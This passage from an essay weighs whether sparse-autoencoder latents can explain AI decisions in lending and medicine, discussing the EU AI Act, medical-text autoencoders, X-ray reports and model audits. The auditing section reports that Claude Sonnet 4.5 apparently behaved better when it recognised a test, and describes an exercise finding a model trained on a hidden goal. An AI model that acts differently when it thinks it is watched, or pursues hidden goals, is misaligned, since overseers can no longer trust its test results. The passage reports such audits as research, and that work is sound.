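With a starting score of −1.5, her total is +0.6, and the lender refuses anyone above zero. The sum is as exact as the one in the scoring table, but the lender can't turn it into accurate reasons. Latent 212 is active for her even though she owns her home, because its rule describes only some of the cases that activate it. It would be wrong to tell her she was refused for renting, and shortening the reason to "high debts" would be a guess. Latent 341 is a bigger problem because nobody can tell her what it stands for, and without its 0.7 her total would be −0.1 and she would get the loan.

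She also can't tell from the list what to change. Paying off debts could alter the strength of many latents at once, and the contributions don't show by how much. The lender could find out by lowering the debt figure and rerunning the model, which would produce the kind of answer the EU court suggested. But this works on any black box, without an autoencoder.

The reasons would be even less reliable if a language model read the application and the lender used an autoencoder only to inspect the model. The latents would leave out part of the activations, so their contributions would no longer add up to the decision, and retraining the autoencoder could produce different latents. Feature extraction is therefore a poor substitute for a scoring table for giving applicants reasons, and it adds little to rerunning the model with changed inputs.

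### Catching a mistake in one case

A doctor or loan officer needs to know when to overrule a model. The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for each system must state how accurate it is and what could reduce that accuracy. They must also include information that helps explain an output, but only "where applicable", so the Article doesn't clearly rule out a black box with good instructions.

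No provider has to comply with Article 13 yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's timeline lists the deadline as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring and the administration of justice. The deadline for AI in medical devices is 2 August 2028, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

American law gives medical software companies an incentive to make their software's reasoning readable. Software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, even if its reasoning is readable.

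Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that current explanation methods help doctors judge a single prediction. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, they discuss chest X-ray heatmaps, which can highlight the right part of the lung without showing what the network detected there. The doctor has to guess whether it was a sign of pneumonia or something irrelevant in the same place, and will tend to assume it was what a doctor would have looked for.

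Latents might fill this gap because their labels identify what the network detected as well as where. Abdulaal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of an image network, had a language model describe the latents, and combined the descriptions of the active ones into a written report on each X-ray. They report results competitive with specialised report-writing systems. The tests compared the generated reports with radiologists' reports, but did not measure whether a doctor who read the latents caught more of the network's mistakes or whether any patient got a better diagnosis.

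O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, tried to make latents more useful for medicine by training autoencoders only on medical text. A general autoencoder's latents must cover everything people write about, which may leave few for diseases. The researchers used about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or roughly 50 million tokens, to train autoencoders on one layer of each of two Gemma-2 models. Their autoencoders explained about 15–20% more of the variation in the models' activations than Google's general ones, Gemma Scope, at every level of sparsity tested. Replacing the activations with their autoencoders' reconstructions also harmed the models' predictions less than using Gemma Scope's did.

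The latents became more medical too. One responded to infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever) and another to the sense of taste, while examples from the general autoencoder included latents for the word "often" and for "a" and "an". The labels for both sets of examples had F1 scores above 0.9, so a high score doesn't show that a latent is medically useful. One latent that O'Neill and colleagues list as clinically relevant responds to "lapse" and is active for both a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus, which are very different medical problems.

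The comparison also favoured the medical autoencoders, because the researchers had trained them on this kind of text. About 94% of the examples came from a single collection of entrance-exam questions. Exam questions usually summarise the relevant symptoms neatly, while hospital notes are full of abbreviations, gaps and copied text. O'Neill and colleagues did not use patient records or measure diagnoses, and they left tests of real-world benefit to future work. They conclude that an autoencoder of reasonable size can learn all the features a subject requires, which goes well beyond this evidence.

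Biologists can better check what latents mean in models of biological sequences, because they can compare the latents with structures known from laboratory work instead of relying on a label written by a language model. O'Neill and colleagues cite work on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, in which latents matched the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes. Other researchers found latents for protein binding sites in ESM-2, a protein model. Such comparisons can show that a latent corresponds to something real, but these studies didn't measure the effect of the latents on patients' treatment.

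The evidence for using latents to catch individual mistakes is therefore indirect. A suitable experiment would show doctors both right and wrong predictions, some with latents and some without, and count how many wrong ones they overruled. It should also count the right predictions they overruled, because a misleading label could persuade a doctor to reject a correct diagnosis.

### Finding a fault that affects many cases

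An auditor can use less reliable explanations than an applicant can, because she can test each suspicion before acting on it. The rule for latent 87 in the credit example mentions age, so an auditor could change the age on thousands of old applications, rerun the model and count how many decisions changed. If the label were wrong, she would have wasted an afternoon, but no applicant would have received a false reason.

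Someone who already knows what fault to look for doesn't need latents. For example, they can check whether a court's risk tool makes more mistakes about one group of defendants than another by comparing its past predictions with what the defendants went on to do. Latents are more useful for suggesting faults that nobody has thought of, and AI companies have begun to use them to look for such faults before releasing language models.

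Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, describes one of these audits. The researchers looked for latents that had become more active during training. Some of them seemed to represent the idea that a situation was fake or a test. When the researchers suppressed such latents and repeated some of the tests, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. This suggests that the original results were good partly because the model recognised that it was being tested, which the researchers could not have learned from the test scores alone.

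The audit shows that latents can change how a company interprets its own safety tests. But Anthropic's researchers were auditing their own company's product, and they did not measure whether the released model caused less harm or compare the audit with an equally thorough one that used no autoencoders.

Researchers at Anthropic had run a more controlled exercise earlier that year, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only chat with the model did not. Autoencoders were among the methods that helped, but searching the training data also worked well, so the result doesn't show that autoencoders were necessary. The exercise also had a known right answer, unlike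 an audit of a commercial model.

An audit with latents can also miss things. O'Neill and colleagues recount that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the largest autoencoder in Anthropic's work on the model had latents for only about 60% of them. They also cite a study in which autoencoders trained on general text had no latents for refusing a request, while those trained on chat conversations did. So even if an auditor finds no latent for an applicant's religion, the model may still use it.

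The European Union's amending law of July 2026 also lets its AI Office order companies to explain the systems it supervises and provide access to them. But other authorities, rather than the AI Office, supervise systems built on general-purpose models in medical devices and the administration of justice, as well as many that financial institutions provide.

Feature extraction currently helps most with auditing. It can suggest more faults for an auditor to test for, but she still has to confirm each one by changing the inputs or checking real outcomes. A search that finds no faults doesn't prove that a model is safe.

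### Approval before use

An organisation usually has to approve a model before its staff can use it. *Recital 72* in the AI Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) says that high-risk systems should be transparent at this stage too, so that organisations can understand how they work and evaluate them. People disagree about how much understanding organisations need, and the answer differs between finance and medicine.

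*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people who used, built or oversaw AI systems in finance. The interviewees ranked accuracy, compliance with regulations, ease of understanding, cost and speed, and explained their choices. They generally treated accuracy and compliance as prerequisites, and some ranked compliance low only because they took it for granted. Ease of understanding determined whether colleagues would adopt a system and could defend its decisions. Cost and speed limited what was practical, and one interviewee warned that nobody would use a model that took an hour to answer.

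Explanations can also fail inside a company. One developer interviewed showed SHAP plots to his bank's business staff, who couldn't follow them because they were used to regression coefficients. He had to explain in simple terms how each variable affected the score. Another interviewee described using a language model to reword SHAP values, and a third stressed that people must keep checking the results by hand. A list of latents would also need to be put in simple terms, and its labels would be only approximately right to begin with.

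Two interviewees said that European banking regulators don't allow black boxes such as neural networks in decision-making. The ban they described doesn't apply everywhere. The developer with the SHAP plots had worked on a black-box credit model in Asia, which he said helped his bank increase its number of credit-card customers by 40% within its accepted level of risk. Evite and colleagues could not verify such accounts. Their sample is mostly European, the paper has not yet passed peer review, and one participant pointed out that a factor might come last only because of how the researchers presented the options.

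Some researchers argue that approval of AI models in medicine should depend on testing, not explanation. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, makes this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding why it works. Medicine has also adopted treatments that had convincing explanations but turned out not to help. London concludes that requiring explainable models even when they are less accurate could harm patients, and that doctors should rely on careful validation of a model for a specific use. Ghassemi and colleagues also recommend rigorous validation, and see explanations mainly as a tool for developers and auditors.

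Rudin wants developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions wherever they can. The pneumonia records from the 1990s are a strong example in her favor, because a model trained on them could test well despite having learned, wrongly, that asthma lowers a patient's risk. A doctor who could read the model might have noticed the mistake immediately.

The example also shows how testing a model can differ from testing a drug. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas a test on old records measures only whether the model predicts what happened under existing care. London's argument is therefore strongest when validation includes a trial in which doctors act on the model's predictions. Such a trial could expose the asthma mistake, but perhaps only after some patients had been sent home. Inspecting the model first would avoid that risk if doctors recognised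 the mistake. An interpretable model can also lead to deaths if it misses many more patients than a black box would, so a hospital still has to compare their accuracy.

Official guidance on medical devices is closer to London's position. In 2024, regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain published joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The regulators ask manufacturers to describe a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic "when available". The principles are not legally binding, and they allow a well-tested device whose logic nobody can explain.

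Feature extraction alone does not satisfy London or Rudin. A list of latents doesn't show that patients do better, which is the evidence London asks for, and the model making the decision is still the kind of black box Rudin objects to. A hospital could use latents before a trial to look for signs that a model has learned something like the asthma pattern, then design the trial to test for it, but approval would still depend on the trial results.
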